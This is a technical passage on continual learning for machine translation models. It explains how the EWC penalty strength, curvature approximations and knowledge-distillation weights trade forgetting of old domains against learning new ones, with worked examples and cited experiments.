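Setting the penalty strength λ to 0 gives plain fine-tuning. Setting it to 1 minimizes the sum of the two domains' losses and gives the same weight as training on both domains together. Raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts the old domain's loss to a quarter and more than doubles the new domain's. All these points lie on one trade-off curve, and no method can do better than this curve because the model has only one weight, whose value determines both losses.

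Near either end of the trade-off curve, a small sacrifice in one domain brings a much larger gain in the other. With λ = 1/9, the weight stops at 0.9, which gives up 1% of the possible improvement on the new domain but leaves the old domain's loss 19% lower than after plain fine-tuning. A weak penalty is therefore nearly always better than none.

Even in this simple case, domains of different sizes need different values of λ. When the loss is an average over examples, a new domain with ten times as much text needs a λ one-tenth as large.

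### Each new domain moves the weight less

Now let the domains keep coming, with the single accumulated penalty that Huszár derived, λ = 1 and a Fisher information of 1 for every domain. When the model reaches the $k$-th domain, whose own best weight is $\mu_k$, the penalty stands for $k-1$ earlier domains, and training minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_k)^2+\tfrac{k-1}{2}(\theta-\theta_{k-1})^2$$

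The solution is

$$\theta_k=\theta_{k-1}+\frac{\mu_k-\theta_{k-1}}{k}$$

which is the formula for a running average. The weight always ends at the mean of all the best values so far, and the $k$-th domain moves it only $1/k$ of the way towards its own. If that distance is 1, the new domain's loss starts at 0.5. Training brings it down to 0.125 when the domain is second in the sequence, 0.32 when it is fifth and 0.405 when it is tenth.

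Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the same stiffening in neural networks. They expected a large network to keep enough freedom to learn later tasks, because its loss is flat in most directions in parameter space.

Mixed training has the same drawback. A model trained on all $k$ domains at once minimises the sum of $k$ parabolas, which has its minimum at the same mean. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) proves more generally that, for any model whose output is linear in its weights and which is trained on squared error, a penalty with λ = 1 and the exact curvature gives the same model as training on all the data.

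In this example, the saturation ratio for the fifth domain is zero, although the model has achieved only 36% of the improvement it could have made there. Only a shortfall beyond that of mixed training is due to the method. The rest comes from using one model for several domains, which may be why the mixed-domain model of Wu and colleagues did worse on IT text than a model adapted to IT alone.

Online EWC, which multiplies old importance by γ, limits this decline. In the one-weight example the total importance levels off, so the newest domain always moves the weight at least $1-\gamma$ of the way toward that domain's optimum. That is 30% with γ = 0.7 and 5% with γ = 0.95.

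A penalty that does not accumulate fails differently. If it always pulls towards the latest weights with the same λ, each new domain moves the weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way to its own optimum, whatever its place in the sequence. With λ = 1, the first of five domains ends up with a sixteenth of the influence instead of an equal fifth. With λ = 4, the fifth domain correctly gets a fifth, but the second domain also gets only a fifth when it is learned, when it should get half.

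In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) showed that the best fixed λ grows with the number of tasks $T$, roughly as $T/\ln T$, for linear models with many weights, where the tasks' ideal weights scatter around a common mean. For any λ chosen without regard to $T$, the average loss eventually rises as tasks are added. The trend also held in a small neural network that classified digits with noisy labels. They suggest tuning λ on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100 for 1,000 tasks, though the exact value from their formula did not match the best one in the digit experiments.

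The penalty strength can also increase from one domain to the next. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that an increasing schedule gives the best possible worst-case rate for linear regression with tasks in random order. With five tasks, the last penalty is three times as strong as the first. The proof assumes that one set of weights fits every task perfectly, and the schedule requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

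In the accumulated form of EWC, the total penalty gets stronger with each domain, so λ does not have to grow with the number of domains. This works only if each domain's Fisher values are the right size and penalize changes in the right directions.

### Two weights, and a conflict that does not exist

When a model has more than one weight, the same weights can often suit two domains. Suppose two features of the input always occurred together in the old domain, so that only the sum of their weights mattered and the old loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$. The old weights are (0, 0). In the new domain the features occur separately, and the loss is $\tfrac12\left[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2+1)^2\right]$, which is lowest at (1, −1). These weights also sum to zero, so the old loss stays at zero, and plain fine-tuning would learn the new domain completely without forgetting the old one.

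EWC does worse. The true curvature of the old loss is the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and EWC keeps only its diagonal, which gives the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. With λ = 1 training stops halfway, at (0.5, −0.5). The new loss falls from 1 to 0.25 when it could have reached 0, and the old domain gains nothing in return. Mixed training would have gone all the way to (1, −1), so this shortfall does count as saturation.

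The same penalty is too weak in the direction (1, 1). A move to $(s,s)$ raises the old loss by $2s^2$, and the penalty charges only $s^2$, half the damage. The table compares EWC with mixed training for three possible new domains, each with a loss of the same shape around a different best point:

| New domain's best weights | Mixed training: old / new loss | Diagonal EWC, λ = 1: old / new loss | λ with the lowest total loss |
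|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 |

A team that tuned λ on the domain at (1, 1) would choose 2, which would then block two thirds of a harmless move towards (1, −1). For the domain at (2, 0), which pulls the model in both directions, mixed training does better than the best λ on both the old and the new domain. Changing λ only moves the model along the diagonal penalty's trade-off curve, and a better curve is possible.

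### What the diagonal costs in neural networks

The full curvature matrix is far too large to store, so Ritter and colleagues used an estimate between the full matrix and its diagonal. They ignored interactions between layers and approximated the curvature within each layer by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how sharply the loss curves with respect to its outputs. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, the two factors together have 34 million, and the diagonal has 17 million. In the two-weight example, the factored form is exact because the input matrix reflects that the two features always occur together.

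One experiment compared the factored and diagonal estimates on 50 versions of shuffled digits, using a deliberately small network. With a penalty strength of λ = 1, the network learned the newest version well, but its accuracy on the first decayed. With λ = 100, it retained the first version but could not learn new ones properly. At every strength reported, the factored estimate scored higher than the diagonal one on both the first and newest versions. With λ = 3, the factored estimate did about equally well on both, but no such balance was found for the diagonal estimate.

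In another experiment a network learned five image collections in order. The table gives the test accuracy on each at the end, in per cent, with one penalty per earlier collection:

| Curvature estimate | Digits | Letters | Clothing | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (EWC) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 |
| Kronecker-factored | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 |

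The first three columns barely differ. On the photographs, the better estimate gained 5.5 points. The network learned the photographs last and had no chance to forget them, so the gain came from reducing saturation caused by the diagonal estimate.

How much EWC's diagonal approximation of the curvature hurts performance depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Heckel trained a network with about 400,000 weights on ten shuffled-digit tasks, and EWC performed nearly as well as training on all the data, even though the approximation was poor. In a much smaller model, with 4,704 random features and one trained layer, EWC did much worse, while a method that kept a compressed record of the gradients (400 random combinations of them per task) still came close to training on everything. When the small model learned the digits two at a time, EWC failed. The errors also accumulate, so the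 gap to joint training widened with each task. Compressed gradient records need a lot of storage. For a model with 7 billion weights, 100 combinations take up about 1.4 terabytes per earlier domain, at two bytes per number.

Language models have far more weights than any of these networks, which may make the errors of the diagonal approximation less harmful. Kronecker factors are also fairly easy to use with language models. *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking* (2021) applies the method to Transformers, the architecture of current language models. A Transformer uses the same layer for every token, so the averages must be taken over tokens as well as examples.

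Researchers disagree about whether the diagonal is much better than a uniform penalty. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, reached 97% on shuffled digits with EWC and 88% with equal importance for all weights. Heckel's uniform penalty came within 2% of the optimum on a similar benchmark, but only after he tuned a separate strength for each layer's weights and biases. Much of the diagonal's benefit may therefore come from how it scales the penalty on one layer relative to another. In theory, the diagonal has a clearer advantage when only a few weights need to change, a case in which Karpel and Soudry (2026) prove that a uniform penalty is inadequate in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*. A full matrix does better still. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*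 (2024) shows, also for linear regression, that the best matrix penalty has an error of the same order as an ideal estimator's, while a uniform penalty does not.

### The same λ means different things

The derivation gives the right λ in the worked examples, but in neural networks it can be wrong by a factor of thousands. Benzing searched for the best strength for EWC and two related methods, synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses, on ten shuffled-digit tasks and six photograph-classification tasks. Synaptic intelligence measures how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss during training, and memory aware synapses measures how strongly the network's output reacts to each weight. Benzing shows that both measures approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

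| Importance measure | Best strength, digits | Best strength, photographs | Accuracy, digits / photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information (EWC) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 97.1 / 73.1 |
| Square root of Fisher information | 2 | 10 | 97.1 / 73.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.2 | 5 | 97.2 / 74.4 |
| Memory aware synapses | 500 | 200 | 97.3 / 73.7 |

The accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other, but the strengths differ by factors of up to 10,000. The digit tasks are all the same size, so if the loss is an average over examples, as is usual, EWC's strength should be 0.5 according to the derivation, but the best value was 1,000, which is 2,000 times larger.

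Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from whether the weights are reset before each task. For EWC on the photographs, Benzing got the best results by resetting them to random values, so the penalty first had to pull them back. With synaptic intelligence, leaving the weights in place lowered the best penalty strength from 5 to 0.5.

The rest presumably reflects the size of the Fisher values and the failure of the quadratic approximation. Fisher values shrink when the model is confident, as Liu and Chang stress, and the batching shortcut that van de Ven examined shrinks them further. A larger λ can compensate if the shrinkage is equal across domains, but it may differ between domains within one sequence.

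Suppose the model became very confident on domain A, so that the Fisher information for A was estimated at 0.01 when the true curvature was 1, while the estimate for domain B was correct at 1. With λ = 1, training on B moves the weight 99% of the way to B's best value, and the model forgets A almost entirely. With λ = 100, the penalty for A is correct, but the penalty for B is a hundred times too strong, so training on domain C moves the weight only 1% of the way to C's best value, when it should move a third of the way. Rescaling each domain's Fisher values to the same mean, as Thompson and colleagues did for their one general domain, would fix this case, but it also erases real differences between domains, for instance when A had ten times as much text as B.

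Far from the old weights, the quadratic approximation can also badly underestimate the increase in loss on old domains, as in the earlier example of a confident prediction. A large λ keeps the weights where the approximation holds, but it causes saturation. Huszár notes that this kind of approximation tends to underestimate uncertainty about the weights when data are limited, which would call for a smaller λ. Ritter and colleagues found the opposite on the shuffled digits. The approximation overestimated the uncertainty, more so because of the diagonal, and the best λ was 3 rather than their formulation's natural value of 1. The error can therefore go in either direction, and it isn't safe to assume one when choosing λ.

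### Learning rate and early stopping

The penalty can also slow training by limiting the step size. Gradient descent on a parabola with curvature $h$ diverges if the step size exceeds $2/h$, and the penalty adds $\lambda F_i$ to the curvature for weight $i$. If the largest Fisher value is 100 and λ is 10, the step size must stay below about 0.002. With plain gradient descent, that limit applies to every weight, including those the penalty leaves free. Even at that limit, a free weight with curvature 1 covers only 63% of the distance to its minimum in 500 steps. On the new domain's test set, this slow training looks the same as too strong a penalty. Lowering λ would seem to fix it, but so would longer training.

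To keep training from diverging, Ritter and colleagues had to lower the learning rate as they raised λ. Benzing found that training with momentum under synaptic intelligence became unstable and occasionally diverged, probably for the same reason. Optimisers such as Adam adapt the step for each weight, so a value of λ found with one optimiser may not suit another.

Short training acts like a penalty. In the one-weight example with no penalty, 69 steps of size 0.01 take the weight to 0.5, where λ = 1 would leave it after full training. With λ = 1, the same 69 steps take it only to 0.38. If a team tunes λ for one pass over the data and then trains for three, the trade-off changes even though λ stays the same.

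Karpel and Soudry prove that in linear regression, a well-chosen step size with a fixed number of steps does almost as well as the best uniform penalty. The best step size shrinks roughly as $\ln T/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, so a step size tuned for 10 tasks should be cut to about 3% of its value for 1,000. This kind of early stopping can't replace a good importance estimate, though, because it limits change in the directions that matter least to the new domain, whether or not they matter to the old one.

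### Choosing λ without the old text

To choose λ, a team has to measure both saturation and forgetting. Saturation can be measured on the new domain's test set, where a λ close to zero will nearly always score best. Forgetting can be measured only on text from the earlier domains, which may no longer be available. The published experiments did not have this problem. Ritter and colleagues picked the settings with the best validation score across all tasks at the end of the sequence, and Benzing chose the strengths for the digit tasks on the test set. Their accuracies are therefore what EWC can reach with a λ that a team without the old data could not have identified.

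Values from other projects are a poor guide. Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, trained a model to fill in missing facts in a large network of facts, such as which country a city belongs to. They split the facts into four tasks by type of relation. The score is on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Training | Forgetting (points, out of 100) | Final score |
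|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.62 | 0.206 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 10.44 | 0.229 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 7.51 | 0.250 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 6.85 | 0.242 |

Forgetting was lowest with λ = 10, but the final score was highest with λ = 1, so tuning for forgetting alone would have set the penalty too high. When the same facts were split into four tasks at random, plain training lost only 2.81 points and EWC lost 5.08. The random tasks had most relations in common, so later training probably kept refreshing the earlier facts, and the penalty interfered with this. Legal text followed by more legal text may behave like the random split, while legal text followed by film subtitles may behave like the split by relation. If a sequence contains both kinds of step, a single λ will be wrong for one of them.

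A separate λ for each domain would solve this in principle. Ritter and colleagues decided against it because the computation needed for tuning grows with every task. In one experiment they tried 13 values of λ. Trying every combination of those values across four domains after the first would take 28,561 training sequences, compared with 13 for a shared value. Tuning one domain at a time would take only 52 runs, but each λ would be chosen without accounting for the domains that follow.

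Huszár suggests a way to estimate forgetting during training without any old text. Each domain's penalty, if centred correctly, approximates how much the loss on that domain has risen. But any error in the penalty is also an error in the estimate. In the two-weight example, the estimated loss on the old domain is 0.25 at both (0.5, −0.5), where the true loss is 0, and (0.5, 0.5), where the true loss is 0.5. Testing on even a few hundred sentences held back from each earlier domain would be a better guide, if the terms under which the team received the text allow it.

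## How knowledge distillation works, and what the distillation weight decides

In the two-weight example, EWC blocked a move that would not have harmed the old domain. Knowledge distillation (KD) penalises only changes in the predictions and puts no direct limit on the weights.

Before training on a new domain starts, the training program copies the model and freezes the copy. Researchers call the frozen copy the teacher and the model that continues training the student. At each position in the new domain's text, both compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is

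$$\mathcal{L}=(1-w)\,\bigl[-\log p(y)\bigr]+w\,\Bigl[-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)\Bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the actual next token, $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. The left-hand bracket is the ordinary loss. The right-hand bracket is the cross-entropy to the teacher's predictions, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The distillation weight $w$ sets the balance between them, so $w=0$ gives plain fine-tuning and $w=1$ ignores the reference translations. Some papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the frozen teacher, so their gradients are the same.

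### How the two targets mix

The two brackets add up to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

$$m(v)=(1-w)\,\mathbf{1}[v=y]+w\,q(v)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Suppose a German–English model has learned IT text and now trains on law. The German word "Anlage" usually means an attachment in an e-mail and an annex in a statute. The model has translated "siehe Anlage" as far as "see the", and the legal reference continues with "annex". The probabilities are invented:

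| Next word | Reference | Teacher | Mixed target, w = 0.1 | Mixed target, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annex | 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.335 |
| attachment | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.420 |
| appendix | 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| page | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.105 |

With $w=0.7$, a student that matched its target perfectly would still write "attachment" in a legal translation. Longer training would not fix this, the simplest form of saturation, because the target itself gives the wrong word the highest probability.

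If legal text always has "annex" in this position, the reference word becomes the most probable only when the teacher's lead for its preferred word is smaller than $(1-w)/w$. The lead here is $0.60-0.05=0.55$ and the limit at $w=0.7$ is 0.43, so the teacher's word stays the most probable. At $w=0.5$ or below, the limit is at least 1, so the reference word always becomes the most probable. There is no conflict where the teacher already favours the reference word. If the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.95, the mixed target at $w=0.7$ gives it 0.965. Distillation therefore hinders learning mainly where the two domains favour different words.

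The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is

$$p(v)-m(v)=(1-w)\bigl(p(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]\bigr)+w\bigl(p(v)-q(v)\bigr)$$

At the start of training the student is identical to the teacher, so the last term is zero and the student moves as in plain fine-tuning, but with smaller gradients. The pull back to the teacher grows as their predictions diverge. It balances the pull toward the reference when the student has moved a fraction $1-w$ of the way from the teacher's probabilities to the reference. In the one-weight example, EWC moved the weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way, so $w=0.5$ corresponds to λ = 1.

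KD needs less storage than EWC. For a model with 7 billion weights, the teacher takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, half of what EWC's old values and Fisher information require, and one teacher is enough no matter how many domains came before. However, KD adds computation, because the training program has to run the teacher as well as the student on every batch.

### From compression to translation

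Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one. These probabilities contain more information than the correct label does. For a picture of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a low probability, but one much higher than it gives "carrot". On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it also learned to match the large one.

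Many of the informative probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits of both networks by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. With $T=2$, the teacher's probabilities in the example change from 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.42, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.12. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the distillation term by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues recommend multiplying the term by $T^2$ to keep its influence constant.

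Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied distillation to forgetting by using a network's own earlier version as the teacher. They recorded the old network's responses to the new task's images, then trained the network to give the correct new labels while keeping those responses. With equal weights on the two losses ($w=0.5$), a network trained on a thousand kinds of object learned to identify birds. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, compared with 50.9% after plain fine-tuning, and its accuracy on birds was slightly higher than with fine-tuning (57.7% against 57.0%). Changing the loss weight produced a curve of the trade-off between the old and new tasks. In both pairs of tasks where they compared the curves, distillation did better than penalizing changes to all network weights equally. They attribute this to the fact that many small weight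 changes can add up to a large change in the output. They did not compare distillation with EWC.

Their network had a separate output layer for each task. The old output layer learned to match the old responses and the new one learned the new labels, so the two targets applied to separate sets of probabilities. A translation model normally has one output layer for all domains, so the probability of "annex" can rise only if the total probability of the other words, including "attachment", falls.

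Dakwale and Monz (2017), in *Fine-Tuning for Neural Machine Translation with Limited Degradation*, tried both designs on an English–German model, adapting it from general text to TED talks and, separately, to medical guidelines. In one version, a single output layer learned from the mixed target. The other version had an output layer for each domain, which removes the conflict from the target but requires knowing each sentence's domain at translation time. Both versions learned the new domain about as well as plain fine-tuning and lost much less quality on general text. Dakwale and Monz left adapting one model to several domains in turn for future work.

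They found $w=0.9$ and $T=2$ best. Their published loss has no $T^2$ factor. If their code had none either, distillation had about a quarter of the influence it would have had with the factor, and the effective weight was nearer to $0.225/(0.225+0.1)\approx0.7$. Differences like this make published weights hard to compare. Among recent work on image networks, *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) sets the distillation weight to 30, and *Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2026) sets it to 0.2 and reports fairly stable results from 0.1 to 0.5.

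Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Training Objective for Continued Training for Domain Adaptation*, used the same loss for a different purpose, to get a better model for the new domain. They thought that fine-tuning on a small corpus made the model forget general knowledge that was still useful there. They compare the method to label smoothing, with the teacher's predictions in place of a uniform distribution. As a test, they trained models on the new domain from scratch, so that general knowledge could reach them only through the teacher's probabilities. Translation improved in three of four cases.

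They tried distillation weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose among them by quality on the new domain, where 0.01 or 0.1 generally did best. A weight of 0.1, the largest they tried, preserved the general domain best. Because these experiments had only one adaptation step and did not require the model to retain the old domain, 0.1 is a doubtful default for a long sequence of domains.

### A fixed weight over several domains

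When a model is adapted to one domain after another, the student trained on each domain becomes the teacher for the next. Li and Hoiem did this when they added several tasks, recomputing the responses for all old tasks each time.

To see what this does, assume that training always reaches its target. For a given input, let $u_k$ be the next-word distribution that the text of domain $k$ would teach, and $g_k$ the model's prediction after learning domain $k$. Then

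$$g_k=(1-w)\,u_k+w\,g_{k-1}$$

The first domain has no teacher, so $g_1=u_1$. After three domains the prediction is

$$g_3=(1-w)\,u_3+w(1-w)\,u_2+w^2u_1$$

and after $k$ domains the first one's share is $w^{k-1}$. With $w=0.7$ and five domains, the shares from oldest to newest are 24%, 10%, 15%, 21% and 30%. The oldest domain has more than twice the share of the next, because the model learned it without having to divide the target with a teacher.

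Cao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, analysed this recursion and give the first domain's share at $w=0.7$ and $k=5$ as 0.072 rather than 0.24. Their formula multiplies every domain's contribution by $1-w$, including the first, which gives $0.3\times0.7^4=0.072$. The shares in that formula add up to only 0.832. The remaining $0.7^5=0.168$ is the share of whatever model acted as teacher while the first domain was being learned. If there was no such model, that share also belongs to the first domain, and its total is $0.072+0.168=0.24$.

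In the paper's main experiment, a general translation model learned IT, Koran, law, medical text and film subtitles in turn. At the end, general text has a share of 0.168 and IT, the first added domain, has 0.072. The paper uses 0.072 to explain why a fixed weight forgets general text, but that figure is too low for general text at every stage.

Wu and colleagues adapted a model to the same five domains with a small distillation weight, which gives very different shares. Their loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the distillation term. Dividing it by 1.1 gives the standard form with $w=0.1/1.1\approx0.09$. The newest domain then has a share of 91%, the one before it 8%, and the one before that less than 1%. After five domains, the general model's share is about six parts in a million.

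The shares describe predictions on the text the student trains on, here the new domain's, so such a number does not mean that the model has forgotten everything else. Predictions on an old domain's text change only as a side effect of that training, and even plain fine-tuning, where every old share is zero, leaves some of the old ability intact. But with $w=0.09$, the distillation term does little to prevent these changes.

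### A weight that grows with each domain

Cao and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with one that depends on the number of domains so far, and called the method dynamic knowledge distillation. They started from the target they wanted, an average over all domains in which each step back in time reduces a domain's influence by a factor α:

$$z_k=\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^k}\left(u_k+\alpha u_{k-1}+\dots+\alpha^{k-1}u_1\right)$$

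The fraction in front makes the shares add up to 1. Everything in the bracket after $u_k$ is α times the bracket from the previous stage, so the target can be written in terms of the previous one:

$$z_k=(1-w_k)\,u_k+w_k\,z_{k-1},\qquad w_k=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha^{k-1})}{1-\alpha^k}$$

The previous model was trained to match $z_{k-1}$, so its output can replace $z_{k-1}$, and we don't need to keep a model for every domain. The result is ordinary distillation with a weight that changes from stage to stage.

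With α close to 1, every domain counts equally. The new domain's weight is $1-w_k=1/(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{k-1})$, which tends to $1/k$, so $w_k$ tends to $(k-1)/k$. With α below 1, the sum levels off and $w_k$ approaches α, so the method turns into distillation with a fixed weight of α. For different domains, Cao and colleagues set α to 0.999. The table compares this with fixed weights for a general model that learns five more domains:

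| Domains added | Newest domain's share, growing weight | Newest domain's share, w = 0.7 | General text's share, growing weight | General text's share, w = 0.7 | General text's share, w = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 30% | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) | 30% | 33% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1/4 (25%) | 30% | 25% | 34% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 1/5 (20%) | 30% | 20% | 24% | 0.007% |
| 5 | 1/6 (17%) | 30% | 17% | 17% | 0.0006% |

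With the growing weight, the model learns the first two added domains more freely than with a fixed weight of 0.7, and the later ones less freely. The general text's share is never larger under the growing weight than under $w=0.7$. Cao and colleagues found that their method kept more general-domain quality than distillation with $w=0.7$, and they credit the growing weight. The derivation does not support that explanation, at least for five domains. Their method also corrected a bias in the output layer, which may account for the difference. They tested removing dynamic distillation, but not combining the correction with a fixed weight.

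In the "Anlage" example, the target depends on when the model is trained on legal text, because $w$ grows with each domain. If law is the second domain, $w$ is 1/2 and the target gives "annex" 0.53 and "attachment" 0.30. If law is the third, $w$ is 2/3 and "attachment" has the higher probability, 0.40 to 0.37. In general, the new domain's word has the higher probability only where the teacher's probability for its own top word exceeds its probability for the new word by less than $1/(k-1)$, which is 0.2 when a general model learns its fifth additional domain.

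A share of $1/k$ also appeared with EWC, where it matched joint training because each parameter needed one value for all domains. Predictions can vary with the sentence, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them. A model trained on all the domains together learns "annex" as the translation in legal sentences, and if it can recognise a sentence as legal, it will give "annex" a probability close to 1. Averaging the predictions for every domain is right only when the sentence doesn't show which domain it belongs to, as when two customers send the same sentence but want different terms. Otherwise, the growing weight sets a target below what the joint model achieves, and the shortfall counts as saturation. A small fixed weight therefore makes forgetting more likely, while a growing one makes saturation more likely.

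The same growing weight is common in image classification, where it does less harm. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets $w=n/(n+m)$ for a network that knows $n$ classes and is learning $m$ more. With steps of 20 classes, the fifth step has $w=80/100$, which equals $(k-1)/k$ for $k=5$. But the paper's distillation term compares student and teacher only on the relative probabilities of the old classes, so the student can match the teacher on these and still give a new class 99% probability. In translation, the teacher gives a probability to every word, so the same weight is a stronger constraint.

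A dominant distillation term can cause problems even in image classification. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) merged the two losses into one mixed target and raised the distillation weight as the network saw more examples. As the weight grew, accuracy on the training data tended to fall, and compensating with high learning rates and many passes over the data could make training diverge.

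Counting domains is also a crude way to set the weight because it ignores their size. The IT corpus of Cao and colleagues has about 223,000 sentence pairs, and the Koran corpus has 18,000. If the general text counts as a domain, the growing weight gives the Koran a third of the target when it arrives. Weighting by number of examples would give it 7% if only the IT corpus were counted alongside it, and far less if the millions of general sentence pairs were included. Neither rule considers how much the domains differ. *Provable Contrastive Continual Learning* (2024) derives error bounds in which the best distillation coefficient depends on the data. In one of its examples, the best value is close to ten, and a coefficient of one gives a much weaker guarantee. The paper recommends adjusting the coefficient for each task.

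Replaying old data also affects the choice of distillation weight. Cao and colleagues stored up to 50,000 old examples and mixed them into each new domain's training data, so the student learned about the old domains from both the teacher and the old text. *An Investigation of the Combination of Rehearsal and Knowledge Distillation* (2022) argues that $n/(n+m)$ was designed for distillation alone and is probably too strong when old data are replayed. It proposes a logarithmic weight that grows more slowly.

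### The bias in the output layer

The last layer of a translation model holds a row of weights $r_i$ for each word $i$ in the vocabulary. The rest of the network turns the sentence so far into a list of numbers $h$, and the score for word $i$ is the dot product $r_i\cdot h$. Cao and colleagues trained an English–German model on IT text and then on law. After the law training, the model no longer produced IT-specific words, even when translating sentences about IT.

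They suspected the output rows. In plain fine-tuning, each training step changes the row of a word that is not the reference by

$$\Delta r_i=-\eta\,p_i\,h$$

where η is the learning rate and $p_i$ the probability the model gave the word. An IT term that never occurs in legal text is never the reference, so every step lowers its score and none raises it. *Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning* (2021) gives the same account for image classes, and adds that the rows of new classes grow longer at each stage.

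With distillation, training stops lowering $p_i$ once it reaches $w$ times the teacher's probability. If no later domain uses the word, this reduction repeats at every stage. After four further domains, the word's probability on the new text is 24% of the original with $w=0.7$ and 0.007% with $w=0.09$.

To test their suspicion, Cao and colleagues measured the ratio of the average row length for new words to that for old words. The ratio was well above its value for joint training when a model was trained on IT and then law. They conclude that the rows of old words shrink. The ratio would also rise if the new rows grew, but either change biases the model towards new words, because a word's score is proportional to the length of its row. If an old and a new word fit the context equally well, but their rows have lengths 0.8 and 1.2, then an old word's score of 4 corresponds to a new word's score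 of 6, which makes the new word $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable.

Their correction divides every row by its length:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert}\cdot h\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_j}{\lVert r_j\rVert}\cdot h\right)}$$

The learnable number γ sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the highest-scoring words. In the example, the two words now have equal scores. The correction helped more when the domains differed than when the model learned successive years of news. This fits the explanation, since news from different years shares most of its vocabulary.

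Experiments on images suggest how much forgetting such a correction can undo. Hinton and colleagues left all examples of the digit 3 out of the distillation data. The small network then made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the output layer's constant offset for "3" was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the errors on threes to 14. They chose the 3.5 on the test set, so the result is a best case, but it shows that the network had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

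Wu, Chen and colleagues found the effect in a network that had learned 100 classes in five steps. When they froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer on all the data, accuracy improved by 20%. It was still lower than in a network trained on everything from the start, so the earlier layers had also lost something that no change to the output layer could restore. In practice, they correct the effect by rescaling and shifting the scores of the new classes with two numbers, which they fit on a small balanced set that includes stored images from old classes.

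*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) multiplies the new classes' scores by the ratio of the old classes' average row length to the new classes'. This needs no old images and preserves differences within each group. It is awkward for translation because most words belong to both old and new domains. Normalising every row avoids having to sort words into the two groups.

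The drawback is that normalisation has to be part of the model from the beginning. In a model trained without it, the lengths of the rows help determine every prediction, so dividing them out would damage the model before any adaptation began. Wu and colleagues started from an existing translation model and left normalisation out as incompatible with it, probably for this reason. Their results for dynamic distillation therefore measure the effect of the growing weight alone.

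## Which texts the earlier model is asked about

The distillation loss compares the student with the teacher at positions in particular texts. So far those texts have come from the new domain, because that is the text the team has. The team could also run both models on old e-mails, text generated by the teacher, or text generated by the student, and each choice would preserve different behaviour.

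### How new-domain text causes both failures

In the "Anlage" example, distillation on legal text causes saturation because it pulls the student towards "attachment" in statutes. It also allows forgetting, because the loss is not computed on e-mails, where the teacher is right. If training on statutes also raises the probability of "annex" in e-mails, no term in the loss penalizes the change, and the model forgets.

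Running the teacher on e-mails instead removes both problems in principle. The student's target is then the reference translation alone for statutes and the teacher's prediction for e-mails. A student that can tell a statute from an e-mail can match both targets.

For a small change Δ in the weights, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student on a collection of texts $X$ is about

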